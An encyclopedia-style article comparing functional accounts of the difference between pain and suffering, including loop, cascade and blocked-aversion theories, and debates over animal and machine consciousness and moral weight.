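# Pain and Suffering: Functional Accounts of the Difference and Its Moral Weight

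## What pain, suffering and control systems are

Pain is an unpleasant experience that usually accompanies bodily injury or the threat of it. Suffering is a broader and less settled idea. It includes the torment of a long illness but also grief, humiliation and despair, and many pains do not involve it. Doctors, psychologists and philosophers distinguish the two but disagree about how they differ. Functional accounts explain the difference by what pain and suffering each do inside the creature that has them. On these accounts, a mechanism makes a creature capable of pain, and perhaps a further one makes it capable of suffering. This matters for ethics because most people take suffering to be a reason to help, and because insects or machines might have such mechanisms too.

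### From injury to suffering

Nociception is the detection of actual or threatened tissue damage by sensory nerves. It can occur without pain. When a surgeon cuts into a patient under general anaesthesia, nerve endings in the skin respond to the scalpel, but the patient feels nothing. Pain also occurs without nociception, as when someone who has lost a leg feels a cramp in the missing foot.

Pain is the experience itself. Ordinary speech obscures this a little, because people say that a pain is "in" the thigh, as though it were a condition of the thigh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pain* tests this idea by supposing that the word did name a physical condition of the thigh. A man with that condition and a completely numb leg would then be in pain while feeling nothing, and a man in agony whose leg was perfectly healthy would have no pain. Both results sound wrong, which suggests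 that people mean the feeling, whatever the state of the leg.

Unpleasantness is the felt badness of a pain, as distinct from its location, quality (burning, stabbing, dull) and intensity. Hardly anyone minds the mild ache in their legs the day after a long walk, and some people like it, but the same ache might be quite unpleasant without the walk to explain it. Neurologists have described patients who report pain but say it does not bother them. Valence is a wider term for the positive or negative character of any mental state for the one who has it. Nausea and fear have negative valence, as do most pains.

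People can suffer without bodily pain, as in grief. Some patients also report pain without suffering. *Associations of suffering with facets of health and well-being among working adults* cites a study by Body and colleagues in which nearly one fifth of emergency patients who reported a high level of pain said they were not suffering. This finding concerns how patients use the two words, so it doesn't settle whether the words refer to different states, but it does make it hard to treat suffering as simply the top of the pain scale.

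Researchers who measure pain usually ask for two ratings, intensity and unpleasantness. *Psychological, cognitive factors and contextual influences in pain and pain-related suffering* proposes adding suffering as a third. Some of the extremely high pain scores that clinics record may come from patients reporting their suffering on the only scale they have. The pain researchers Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall had earlier complained that the word "unpleasant" doesn't capture the "misery, anguish, desperation, and urgency" of some pains.

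### The official definition of pain

According to the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), pain is "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that either accompanies real or possible damage to the body's tissues or is like the experiences that do. The World Health Organization and many other bodies have adopted this definition. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) describes how a task force arrived at the 2020 wording.

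The previous definition, from 1979, ended with "or described in terms of such damage". Critics objected that this tied pain to speech and so neglected newborn babies and animals. The philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues, whom the task force consulted, also thought the old wording confused being in pain with how others can tell. The new definition drops the reference to description. The task force's notes to it add that a human or an animal unable to communicate may still be in pain, and that pain cannot be inferred from activity in sensory neurons alone.

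The task force's 2019 draft called pain "aversive" instead of "unpleasant". Of the 808 people who commented, 41.7 per cent were satisfied with the draft as a whole and 41.5 per cent were dissatisfied. Some found "aversive" obscure and hard to translate, and others pointed out that people, such as athletes, do not always avoid pain. Raja and colleagues explain that "unpleasant" describes a negative feeling, while "aversive" describes a negative feeling that changes what someone is motivated to do. The task force thought both words fitted and went back to "unpleasant", the simpler one.

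Its reason was mostly practical, but the choice between the two words also bears on a dispute among philosophers. "Unpleasant" describes how pain feels, while "aversive" describes what it does. Anyone who explains pain by its function starts with what it does, and so has to account for the athletes. The usual answer is that pain still pushes a runner to stop, but the wish to finish is stronger.

### Suffering has no agreed definition

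Svenaeus (2026), in *The importance of enworlded selfhood for understanding chronic pain-related suffering*, points out that the IASP has never defined suffering, not even the suffering that comes from pain. Noe-Steinmüller, Scherbakov and colleagues (2024), in *Defining suffering in pain*, searched the literature for attempts to define pain-related suffering and found 111 relevant articles but no consensus. Drawing on these articles, they defined it as a "severely negative" experience, complex and changing over time, that people have when they feel that their integrity as a self and their identity as a person are under threat.

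Much of this goes back to the physician Eric Cassell, who argued from 1982 onwards that suffering is severe distress at events that threaten to break a person apart. On this view, even strong pain is not suffering until it threatens the person as a whole. A patient of Cicely Saunders, the founder of the modern hospice movement, said that the pain had started in the back, "but now it seems that all of me is wrong". *The dual structure of 'total pain'* (Fajardo-Chica, 2026) quotes this remark and uses this sense of wholeness as the test for suffering. By that test, profound grief can be suffering on its own, but a stiff joint, thinning hair and reduced stamina together are not suffering unless the person feels them as affecting the whole of life.

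Svenaeus reports that Timothy Wideman, Peter Stilwell and colleagues find such a definition too restrictive, because animals, small children and people with severe cognitive disabilities may have no idea of themselves as persons under threat. Stilwell and colleagues therefore distinguish the narrative self, the life story that a person can tell, from the minimal self, the bare sense that an experience is one's own. They interviewed twelve people with chronic pain, several of whom recalled episodes in which thought, time and personality seemed to drop away. One said, "I'm just this ball of pain. I'm not even a person." The interviews are good evidence that suffering can continue when the narrative self is lost. They are weaker evidence about creatures that never had a narrative self, because everyone interviewed could later put the experience into words.

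Other writers deny that suffering has to be an experience. Ordinary English gives some support to this view, since we say that a team suffers a defeat or a business suffers a loss. *Objective suffering* (2025) observes that if suffering is an objective condition of a life, people can be wrong about their own suffering, much as they can be wrong about whether they are seriously ill. That mistake is much harder to make sense of if suffering is an experience.

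### Functional accounts

A functional account identifies a mental state by what causes it and what it does, regardless of what it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple account of pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of the state, anxiety, and, unless a stronger desire conflicts, wincing or moaning. By including other mental states as well as behaviour, this account improves on behaviourism, the older view that equated pain with a disposition to behave in certain ways. Behaviourists had trouble explaining people who hide their agony and actors who fake it.

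Defining pain by way of belief, desire and anxiety may look circular, since those are mental states too. The philosopher David Lewis removed the circle with a technique from the logician Frank Ramsey. One replaces every mental word with a variable and claims only that there are states related in the right way:

∃x ∃y ∃z ∃w (injury tends to cause x, and x tends to cause y, z and w, and x tends to cause wincing or moaning)

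Here x stands for pain, y for the belief, z for the desire and w for the anxiety. A full theory would add clauses that define y, z and w by their own causes and effects. A creature is in pain when some state inside it plays the role of x.

The formula does not mention nerves, so functional accounts allow pain in machines and in bodies unlike ours. In humans x might be the firing of certain nerve fibres, in a Martian some state of silicon, and in an android something else. Which animals and machines qualify depends on what the role includes. Many animals may fail to qualify if it includes beliefs and anxiety, while some very simple devices will qualify if it includes only a tendency to withdraw from damage.

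The standard worry about functional accounts of pain is that they may leave out what pain feels like. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China passing messages by satellite to one another and to an artificial body, so that together they reproduced the functional organisation of a single human brain. Block thought it plain that the crowd as a whole would have no feelings, even though each person in it would. If he is right, a system could be in a state with all the causes and effects of pain without feeling pain.

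Lewis (1983), in the *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, rejected the objection that functionalism leaves out how pain feels. Lewis argued that having pain and feeling pain are the same thing, so a theory of which states are pains is already a theory of how those states feel. Lewis granted that someone could know every functional fact about the taste of Vegemite, a yeast spread, and still not know what it is like to taste it, but held that this person lacks the abilities to recognise and imagine the taste, not information about it.

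Other functionalists answer that Block's crowd is a problem only for crude definitions, and that anything that fills a sufficiently detailed role must have the feeling. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the more detail a definition contains, the fewer creatures unlike humans can satisfy it. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether crabs or computers suffer. The dispute is unresolved, so showing that a machine fits some functional account of suffering will persuade only those who already accept that anything with the right function has the feeling.

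### Control systems and self-models

Several functional accounts of pain borrow the idea of a control system from engineering. A control system compares a measured quantity with a target and acts to reduce the difference, which engineers call the error. A thermostat does this with room temperature. The system then measures the result of its action and adjusts what it does next, in a loop called feedback.

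Pain roughly fits the pattern. A hand touches a hot pan, it hurts, the hand pulls back and the pain eases. The fit is better if pain exists to change behaviour than if it exists to report damage. An introductory essay from 1000-Word Philosophy (2025) argues that pain reports damage rather badly. Harmless things can hurt in a situation that feels threatening, and a stimulus may stop hurting once a person learns that it is harmless. The pain system's job may instead be to prompt actions that keep the body safe.

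A self-model is a system's internal representation of itself, including its present and expected states. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, in the lecture *Being No One*, describes it as a model "of the system in which it occurs as a whole". A person's self-model includes their sense of where their arms and legs are and their expectation that tomorrow's visit to the dentist will hurt. A thermostat has no self-model because it measures the room but doesn't represent itself. Metzinger calls the conscious kind a phenomenal self-model, so a robot that tracks its own position and battery can have a self-model whether or not it has any experience. A self-model allows a system to represent a pain as its own and as something that will still be there in an hour.

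### Moral status and moral weight

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines having moral status as counting morally for one's own sake. Kicking a dog is wrong at least partly because of what it does to the dog, whereas the wrong in kicking a parked car is done to its owner.

Moral weight is how much a being's welfare, or a given state of it, counts compared with another's. A dog and a child both have moral status, but most people would treat an injured child before an injured dog. Weight also varies within one life, where a month of despair counts for more than a stubbed toe. Some writers use the terms differently. Rethink Priorities' *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species* uses "moral status" for the degree to which an animal's welfare matters, and distinguishes it from capacity for welfare, the range of how good or bad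 the animal's life can be. Someone might give a hen's suffering less weight because a hen's life cannot get as bad as a human's, or because equally bad suffering counts for less in a hen. Evidence about hens' minds could overturn the first reason but not the second.

If pain alone confers moral status, then even a simple device has moral status if it meets a minimal definition of pain. Someone who thinks that only suffering matters morally can accept that very simple systems can be in pain without giving them moral status. But that person needs to explain what suffering adds to pain, why the addition matters morally, and why the pain of an animal that may lack it should not count.

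## Suffering as a loop over pain that cannot be reduced

On one functional account, suffering is what happens when a mind that can represent itself meets pain it cannot escape. A participant named Brent proposed this in an online debate about animal consciousness with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an artificial intelligence researcher. A transcript went online in December 2015, and a commenter later reposted some of Brent's remarks on the forum LessWrong, under a post about whether neural networks can suffer. The reposted excerpt defines both pain and suffering in four short paragraphs.

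### The definition of pain

Brent defines pain as any input that makes an algorithm switch to another mode "specifically to reduce the likelihood of receiving that input again". An algorithm is any procedure that turns inputs into behaviour, whether in a brain or a computer. By this definition, the signal from a thorn in a dog's paw is pain because it makes the dog limp to keep weight off the paw, so the signal comes less often.

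Cattle that hear thunder may bunch together, but this has no effect on the thunder, so the sound is not pain on this definition. The word "specifically" also excludes lucky side effects. A punch that knocks a boxer out prevents him or her from feeling more punches, but losing consciousness is not a mechanism for avoiding them.

Brent doesn't say whether a response's function is what it evolved or was designed to do, or what it actually achieves. Only the first reading works, because Brent defines suffering in terms of pain that the system cannot make less likely. If a response had to succeed before its cause counted as pain, no such pain could exist. On the first reading, an incurable backache is still pain, because resting and guarding the back exist to reduce it, even when they fail.

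Brent's definition is broad enough to count hunger as a pain, because hunger makes an animal look for food and eating makes hunger less likely. Itching, nausea and feeling cold also qualify. The definition is closer to negative valence in general than to bodily pain, except that it doesn't mention how anything feels. It may also cover thermostats, and one commenter on LessWrong objected that a thermostat turning on the heating is not in pain.

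### The definition of suffering

Brent holds that suffering consists of the "loops that a self-referential algorithm gets into" when it meets a pain and cannot make that pain less likely in future. So a system in pain suffers only if it refers to itself (which requires a self-model), cannot reduce the future pain, and loops.

Brent doesn't spell out the steps of the loop, but a night with toothache suggests what they might be. The patient takes a tablet, but the tooth still hurts. The patient's self-model now includes being in pain at three in the morning and, probably, at six. That is a further unwelcome input, so the patient tries again to relieve the pain, fails again, and updates the self-model again.

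If any one of these conditions is missing, there is pain but no suffering. Someone who touches a hot pan has a self-model but escapes at once. Someone with incurable pain who has stopped fighting it and no longer dwells on it is not looping, so on the loop account they are not suffering, though they would be if suffering were simply inescapable pain. A fox in a trap cannot escape, but if it has no self-model, it keeps pulling and biting, in pain but not suffering. Many people will find that hard to accept, since a trapped animal is one of the first examples of suffering they would think of.

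The account could explain why the emergency patients who reported a high level of pain said they were not suffering, since they were in hospital and could expect relief. This explanation is a guess, but researchers could test it by asking such patients what they expect. The account fits grief less well. Its definition of pain is broad enough to include a painful thought about someone who has died, and a mourner may be unable to stop such thoughts from coming back. But the thought would also have to push the mourner into behaviour whose function is to keep it away, and many mourners instead seek out such thoughts by looking at photographs.

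It is also unclear whether the system must actually be unable to reduce the pain or must only expect to be. Brent writes "cannot", but expectation drives the loop in the toothache example. A patient who doesn't know their illness will clear up tomorrow could loop exactly as a patient with an incurable illness does, and someone with an incurable illness who firmly believes in a useless remedy might not loop at all. Expectation seems the better reading, because a self-model can only contain what the system expects.

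Brent says plainly that all pain is bad. The next sentence defines suffering but breaks off without saying how bad it is. The rest of the excerpt suggests that Brent thinks suffering is much worse than pain alone. Brent proposes that people should pause before slaughtering an animal for food if it comforts others in distress, because comforting may be a sign of suffering. That advice makes most sense if suffering is a much stronger reason to spare an animal than pain alone.

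### Why social mammals might suffer more

Brent thinks that social mammals have much more "suffering-per-unit-pain" than other animals because they experience each pain several times over. They experience the raw input, models of themselves, their social selves, and their future selves having it, and models that draw on related memories. Self-awareness adds further layers of recursion, which presumably means that the animal also represents itself forming these models.

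Suppose a nurse hurts his back while lifting a patient. He feels the pain, and he also thinks of himself as injured. He imagines his colleagues resenting the extra shifts, and wonders whether he will still be in pain next winter. He remembers that his father's back never recovered. Any of these thoughts might trouble him more than the pain itself.

Representing a pain doesn't automatically hurt. A doctor can form a detailed picture of a patient's pain without feeling any, and remembering last year's toothache is usually painless. Brent needs to explain why a model of one's own present or future pain should hurt when these do not. Some layers may even ease suffering. The nurse might picture his colleagues being kind about it, or himself back at work by spring. If so, what the layers contain matters at least as much as how many there are.

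*Quick general thoughts on suffering and consciousness* quotes a rival explanation of why social animals might suffer more. Barbara Finlay, who writes on the neuroscience of pain, proposes that evolution increased pain and sickness behaviour in humans compared with other primates because humans can ask for help and have a reasonable chance of getting it. On Finlay's proposal the pain itself is greater, whereas on Brent's the same pain has more layers on top. Both could be true, but only Finlay's implies that a person who is alone, injured and not thinking about the future may still be in far more pain than a monkey with the same injury.

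### The loop in numbers

A simple calculation, which is not Brent's, illustrates how a loop could turn a modest pain into a great deal of suffering. Suppose a steady pain has size s, and that on each pass round the loop the system represents its current state again at a fraction g of its strength. Engineers call g the gain. After one pass the total is s + gs, after two it is s + gs + g²s, and so on. As long as g lies between −1 and 1, the total settles at

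s + gs + g²s + g³s + … = s/(1 − g)

| Gain g | After 1 pass | After 2 passes | After 5 passes | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.50s | 0.75s | 0.66s | 0.67s |
| 0.5 | 1.50s | 1.75s | 1.97s | 2s |
| 0.9 | 1.90s | 2.71s | 4.69s | 10s |
| 1 | 2s | 3s | 6s | no limit |

If suffering is whatever the loop adds to the original pain, then a gain of 0.5 produces one unit of suffering per unit of pain, and a gain of 0.9 produces nine. When the gain is near 1, small differences have large effects. Going from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total, including the original pain, from 10 units to 20. Two animals with the same injury and slightly different minds could therefore be in very different states. At a gain of 1 or more, the total grows without limit, which no real brain could sustain, so exhaustion or distraction would have to stop it at some point.

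A negative gain represents reflection that soothes. At −0.5, the total settles at two thirds of s, so a creature with this gain is better off than one that cannot reflect. The idea of a loop doesn't determine whether the gain is positive or negative, and it may well change from positive to negative when a frightened patient has a good talk with a doctor.

Once avoidance succeeds and the pain stops, nothing new enters the loop, and each pass leaves only a fraction g of the previous total. At a gain of 0.5 the total halves with every pass, but at 0.9 it takes seven passes to fall below half, somewhat like the way people stay upset for a while after something has stopped hurting. Escaping early also keeps the total much lower. At a gain of 0.9, it never exceeds 2.71s if the creature escapes after two passes, but approaches 10s if the creature cannot escape.

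In the calculation, the total rises smoothly with the gain and with the time spent in pain, so there is no sharp line between pain and suffering. Brent's definition seems to require one, since a system either gets into a loop or doesn't. One could draw the line where the loop adds more than the original pain, but that would be arbitrary.

### Replies to the proposal

The commenter who reposted the excerpt thought the definition of suffering was the most important part, and added that meditation makes people better at untying such loops. In the calculation, meditation would lower the gain and leave the pain unchanged.

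One of the two people who wrote the original post replied that the idea had some explanatory power and "somehow feels right". But this author did not understand self-reference well enough to have a mechanistic model of the loop, and nobody in the exchange supplied one. Such a model would have to specify what in the brain does the representing and what sets the gain. It would also have to distinguish suffering from ordinary planning, in which people also alternate between thinking about a problem and picturing themselves dealing with it.

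The same author worried that the view conveniently allows people to go on eating animals, and suspected motivated reasoning. The commenter agreed that this was a risk. A convenient view can still be true, and Brent's is less convenient than it looks. Pigs, cattle and sheep are social mammals, so they are among the animals that Brent thinks suffer most from a given pain. The view offers a better excuse for eating chickens and fish, but Brent also holds that pain is bad in any animal.

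Another objection is that reflection may relieve more suffering than it causes. In the discussion under *I Really Don’t Understand Eliezer Yudkowsky’s Position on Consciousness*, a post by the LessWrong user Jemist, one commenter reported finding, on close inspection, a good deal of suffering they hadn't noticed before, and said that noticing it helped. The commenter concluded that creatures unable to observe their own condition might suffer more than those that can. This is one person's experience, and a creature that cannot reflect may have none of the worries that reflection both causes and relieves. But it suggests that lacking a self-model could make some suffering worse, a possibility that Brent's layers leave out.

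### Yudkowsky's stronger claim

Brent allows that a creature without a self-model can be in pain, but Yudkowsky thinks that without reflection there is nobody to feel it. He set out this view in a 2014 Facebook post about pigs, which the blogger Cube Flipper (2026) quotes in *On the phenomenological shift known as stream entry*. Yudkowsky wrote that a pig grunting with satisfaction lacks most of the "reflectivity overhead" that would make there be someone to have the pleasure, and that it is not having a simpler version of human pleasure.

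He argued from a comparison with a simple neural network, a program that learns by adjusting numerical weights whenever it makes an error. Hardly anyone thinks these adjustments hurt, and Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't imagine anyone inside the network to feel them. But when people watch a pig, he says, they tacitly imagine an "inner listener" who experiences what is going on in its brain. He thinks producing such a listener probably takes cognitive reflection, "a big frontal cortex and so on".

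Neural networks are a good test of the difference between the two views. An error signal is an input that changes how the network operates to make similar errors less likely. It therefore seems to meet Brent's definition of pain, and Brent holds that all pain in that sense is bad. Yudkowsky treats the same case as an obvious example of something nobody feels.

In other passages Jemist quotes, Yudkowsky writes that once a system has a reflective self-model, even a very simple algorithm running on top of it will feel like something, because there is then a person for it to happen to. He says he would be truly shocked to find that newborn babies are sentient, but he would still be very averse to causing a baby pain, because it might do harm later, when the child has become sentient. He also gives "serious consideration" to the idea that he is conscious only when he wonders whether he is.

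Late in 2025, Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that chickens do not have qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the sting of a burn. The remark went viral, and many readers found it outrageous. It was consistent with an earlier tweet that Jemist quotes, in which Yudkowsky asked why people who worry about chickens don't also worry about GPT-3, an early large language model, and added that neither was sentient.

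The blogger Rival Voices tried to explain Yudkowsky's chicken remark in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Thinks Chickens (and Babies) Aren’t Conscious and I Know Why*, using a distinction from the philosopher Ned Block. Phenomenal consciousness is having experiences at all. Access consciousness is having information available for reasoning, report and the control of action. Most people assume that a baby or a hen can have phenomenal consciousness without much access consciousness. On this interpretation, Yudkowsky thinks that nothing has experiences unless it can reflect on its own mental states, so a newborn can withdraw from a needle and shriek because of nociception without feeling anything.

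Rival Voices compares the two positions to two beliefs about a refrigerator light. Most people think the light of experience is always on and looking inward reveals it. Yudkowsky thinks looking inward switches it on. Anyone who checks will find the light on in either case, so checking cannot settle which view is right. Rival Voices classes Yudkowsky's view as a higher-order theory of consciousness, which holds that a mental state is conscious only if the mind also represents that state. A minority of philosophers hold such theories, and fewer still think people are conscious only while wondering about it.

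### The case for Yudkowsky's view

A reader of Rival Voices suggested a motive for the view. If consciousness comes from computation, then either every computation is conscious, even those in a calculator or in gravel, or only some special kind is, and reflection is an obvious candidate. This is a reasonable argument against counting the simplest systems, but it does not single out reflection. Jemist lists other things brains do that might matter instead, such as predicting their own sensory input and combining the different senses into one scene. Jemist objects that Yudkowsky never explains how he ruled these out, and gives Yudkowsky's theory a probability of about 15 per cent.

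Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, answered Jemist with a reconstruction of the method. The method is to start with the things people say about consciousness, such as that the redness of red is indescribable, and look for the mental processes that cause them to say so, rather than start by asking what consciousness is. Someone who finds an algorithm that would produce the same remarks for the same reasons can then see what it needs in order to work and check whether chickens have those things. Soares compared this to opening the back of a watch. A person who has seen how the gears move the hands can be confident about the mechanism, even if the neighbours still attribute the movement to spirits.

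Soares wrote that Yudkowsky has a long list of components that an algorithm needs in order to be conscious, but Yudkowsky has not published the list, so others cannot check it. One commenter found it hard to believe that Yudkowsky had a working theory of consciousness that differed in important ways from existing ones and had decided it wasn't worth writing up.

Soares also made a concession that weakens the argument about animals. Building an algorithm that talks about consciousness as humans do would prove that its builder understood consciousness, but Soares did not claim that everything conscious must talk that way. A chicken might have the part of the algorithm that produces experience but not the part that produces talk about consciousness. To rule this out, Yudkowsky would have to show which part does what, and his readers haven't seen him do so.

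### Objections

Several critics think that Yudkowsky has confused having experiences with having a self. One of Jemist's commenters cited the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who distinguishes how conscious someone is, what they are conscious of, and their consciousness of being a self. Parts of the sense of self can also be changed or lost separately. Experimenters can make people feel that a rubber arm belongs to them, and amnesia can destroy a person's memory of their life without ending experience. The commenter concluded that chickens may well have "selfless pain". Another replied that this assumes chickens experience anything, which is what it needs to prove. The reply is fair, since all of Seth's examples come from humans, who might keep some basic self-model throughout.

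The second commenter also suggested that Yudkowsky may require reflection for suffering but not for pain, which would bring his view close to Brent's. But the 2014 post counts against this reading, because in it Yudkowsky denies that anyone is there to experience the pig's pleasure or pain.

Introspection gives limited help in deciding whether consciousness requires reflection. Cube Flipper argues that experience plainly continues when reflective thought falls away, as people report after meditation or ketamine, and suspects that Yudkowsky hasn't examined his own experience closely enough. But people give these reports afterwards, when they are reflecting again. The writer Brian Tomasik points out that remembering an event may be the first time a person asks whether they were conscious of it, and that people can clearly "remember" being conscious during events that never happened. Tomasik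 also mentions that some basic noticing of one's own states might run all the time without explicit thought. People absorbed in a task would then be conscious, and a theory based on reflection would have much less reason to exclude animals.

On his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik predicts that sharp distinctions of this kind will become less convincing as neuroscience replaces them with more detailed accounts. If reflection comes in degrees, as many mental abilities do, then a pig might reflect a little and feel a little. Yudkowsky describes a pig as having less reflectivity than a person, but he draws a conclusion about whether it has any experience at all.

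Some animals may also have self-models. Jemist's commenters quote the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who holds that any animal able to direct its own attention must have a model of that attention, just as it needs a model of its body to move well. Graziano guesses that most mammals and birds have one. In one experiment, researchers gave pigs a drug that caused anxiety and rewarded them for pressing one lever repeatedly when anxious and for alternating between two levers when not. The pigs then applied the rule to anxiety from other causes. This suggests that they can distinguish between their own emotional states, although the commenter who described the experiment admits that they may have been responding to physical symptoms such as a racing heart. Both examples make it harder to assume that farm animals lack the kind of reflection Yudkowsky has in mind, though neither is an example of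 it.

Cube Flipper's best argument is evolutionary. Bodily feelings, pleasant and unpleasant, help an animal avoid collisions and keep its body intact. Chickens need to do this as much as people do, so it would be strange if the feelings had evolved in people but not in chickens. Yudkowsky could answer that chickens have the mechanism without the feeling. He would then have to explain why the same mechanism feels like something in humans, and he would again appeal to reflection.

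Expert opinion is heavily against Yudkowsky. *Eliezer Yudkowsky's View On Consciousness Doesn't Make Any Sense* states that nearly every researcher on animal consciousness thinks other mammals and birds are conscious, largely because they behave as if they are. *An emerging new picture of animal consciousness* (2024) reproduces the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which had 88 signatories and finds "strong scientific support" for conscious experience in both groups. Yudkowsky would not accept behaviour alone as evidence, because he thinks a creature could behave that way and feel nothing. But that reasoning makes it hard for any observation of a chicken to count against his view, unless it is evidence of reflection.

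Even someone who finds Yudkowsky's view of animal minds fairly convincing has reason to be careful about acting on it. A person who is 80 per cent sure that chickens feel nothing still thinks there is a one in five chance that they do, and farmers kill billions of chickens a year. *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*, an earlier critique, reports that many people cite his view as their reason for not being vegan.

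## Suffering as interrupted goals and blocked escape

Other functional accounts locate suffering in how pain affects everything else the mind is trying to do, rather than in the mind's picture of its own pain, as the loop account does. In *From Pain to Suffering*, a chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine*, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky (2005) argued that severe and lasting pain becomes suffering when it disrupts so many other goals that the person can hardly think about anything else. He had already tried out the idea in a conference paper, also titled *The emotion machine* (1999).

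### Minsky's cascade

Minsky describes a mind as a collection of "resources", each with a particular job. He uses "pain" for the first sensations an injury produces and "suffering" for what happens when their effects escalate. His example is Joan, who tripped on a step yesterday and today has a terrible pain in her knee.

The pain fixes her attention on the knee and gives her a new goal: to get rid of whatever is causing the pain. On the website Edge, Minsky described the same step using the example of a pinched toe, where ending the pinch becomes the "paramount goal".

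The goal of relieving pain can take priority only if other goals lose it. Suppose Joan is working on an important report that she plans to deliver tomorrow, and she drops her pen. So far this shift in priorities is useful, since people who kept to their plans however much pain they felt might ignore a serious injury. If Joan found a pill that worked, she could go back to the report.

But if nothing works, the mental resources Joan was using for the report stay unavailable, and the disruption spreads in what Minsky calls a cascade, because each part of the mind that can't do its job becomes a source of distress. Joan starts to fear that she will miss her trip. Minsky lists other complaints of people in lasting pain, including frustration at not being able to think, dread of becoming helpless and shame at burdening friends. All of these compete for whatever attention is left.

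Eventually the cascade reaches the resources Joan needs to end the pain, and she cannot concentrate enough to work out what to do next. Minsky calls this "a terrible circle", because the pain that should make her solve the problem prevents her from solving it. She also fails to reach the medicine shelf, but only because her leg hurts too much to walk on. The philosophers Fulkerson and Cohen, in *The Agony of Reason*, call the bond between suffering and human rationality "unsteady", and Joan's case is one way it could fail.

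On Minsky's account, Joan can suffer even if her pain is curable. She would be suffering until a friend handed her the pill. Minsky thinks that reflecting on her condition makes it worse, but he doesn't require reflection for suffering. A trapped fox without a self-model could therefore suffer on his account if the pain drove out all its other goals, whereas on the loop account it would be in pain but not suffering.

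Minsky thinks humans have more to lose when pain disrupts their goals. He says this disruption was only a small inconvenience until our ancestors evolved reflective thought and long-range plans, which the old reactions to pain now wreck. He suggests that the ruinous effects of chronic pain are a kind of "programming bug" that natural selection never favoured. It isn't obvious how to fix this bug, because if all pain faded after a few weeks, people would stop protecting injuries that take longer to heal.

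Minsky also proposes that minds learn to avoid trouble by building up "critics", resources that each recognise one kind of mistake. A corrector stops a hand already moving towards a flame. A suppressor vetoes the movement before it begins, and a censor works so early that the person never thinks of touching the flame. Pain presumably helps to train these critics. As her knee gets worse, Joan thinks that she shouldn't have turned while lifting a box. But once her critics can recognise that mistake, another month of pain adds little to their training, and they can't undo the injury. Critics may even add to the paralysis. Minsky thinks that someone with too many of them switched on would find fault with everything, including their own goals, and lose the urge to put anything right.

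### Disruption and unpleasantness

Minsky imagines a reader asking why all this machinery couldn't run without making people uncomfortable. He answers that discomfort is largely the disruption of one's other thoughts. *Marvin Minsky, The Emotion Machine, chapter 3*, a set of unsigned reading notes, rejects this answer. According to the notes, dread and shame are added burdens that come with a pain, not parts of it, and a creature might rate damage as "strongly dispreferred" and avoid it without feeling anything.

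Patients with pain asymbolia recognise pain but do not mind it. Minsky suggests that they have lost whatever sets off the cascade. According to the notes, however, losing the mental anguish shouldn't remove the physical unpleasantness. This objection seems right, because a stubbed toe is unpleasant at once, before it has disrupted any plans. Unpleasantness therefore needs some other explanation, though suffering could still be the cascade.

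In *Painful intelligence*, the computer scientist Aapo Hyvärinen (2022) holds that suffering comes mainly from frustration, an agent's failure to reach a goal or reward that it wanted or expected. In the chapter *Defining suffering*, he excludes physical pain and uses the word "suffering" only for mental pain. On this view, Joan's knee hurts, but she suffers from the unfinished report and the trip she may miss. These added burdens are all of her suffering, so the unpleasantness of her knee pain does not have to be explained in terms of the report.

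Pleasure is also a problem for Minsky's account. He points out that intense pleasure, too, narrows attention, crowds out other thoughts and puts one goal above the rest. He even suggests that the more pleasure a person feels, the more of their mind it may have switched off. But we do not say that a person absorbed in pleasure is suffering, so disruption alone cannot be enough. The person must also want the state to end, and Minsky's account depends on that wish at least as much as on the cascade.

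The evidence for cascades is thin. Minsky concedes that they would be hard to demonstrate and hopes that brain scanners will one day show them. For now, he relies on the variety of complaints that suffering people make. But those complaints would be just as varied if the suffering came first and caused the disruption.

### Edelman on blocked aversion

In *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI*, the psychologist Shimon Edelman (2022) claims that suffering may follow when a system wants to escape the state it is in but cannot act on that aversion, whether the obstacle is internal or external. On his account, the state must be an experience. He assumes that some computational property turns states into experiences, so machines could have them too, and he mentions several candidates for this property without choosing between them.

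Edelman's argument starts from evolution. An animal gains nothing by sensing its surroundings unless it can act on what it senses. Over many generations, and within a single life, success and failure make some states attractive to the animal and others aversive, and it feels some of the aversive ones as pain. Edelman thinks the feeling matters because it obliges the animal to act, whereas the animal could ignore mere information about damage.

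Breathing, for example, usually happens without anyone noticing. Edelman quotes the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, who observed that panic sets in when automatic adjustments can no longer keep the blood gases within bounds and the person has to act, perhaps by pulling something off their face. Edelman describes the prospect of imminent suffocation as the epitome of suffering.

Edelman also draws on theories in which the brain constantly predicts what will happen and tries to reduce its errors. One of them equates valence with how fast the error is falling:

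valence = −dE/dt

where E is the prediction error and t is time. If the error drops from 10 units to 8 in a minute, valence averages +2 units a minute. If it rises from 8 to 10, valence averages −2. But if it stays at 10 for a year, valence is zero all year, so on this formula a severe pain that never changes would be neutral. A later version uses the rate at which the system expects its error to fall, and someone who expects no improvement would again score zero. Edelman cites these theories only to argue that machines built to predict might sometimes feel pain. They don't explain the suffering he describes, where the state is bad and nothing the system does can change it.

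Edelman also cites a theory from Kolodny and colleagues that does better here. In their model, several parts of a mind bid to control behaviour, and each stakes some of a limited resource called confidence. Success replenishes the stake. An overconfident part loses confidence when it fails, which keeps the bids honest, and pain is the experience of the resource running down. Edelman extends this to all felt pain, provided that the loss affects the whole system in a way it cannot ignore. A person playing a video game can ignore the health bar, but losing points would hurt if engineers wired the bar to the player's vital organs. Edelman adds that a self-driving car wired in this way would feel pain when it strayed out of its lane. That is a larger step than he acknowledges, because the player could already feel pain and the wiring only adds a new cause, while it is still in question whether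 the car can feel anything.

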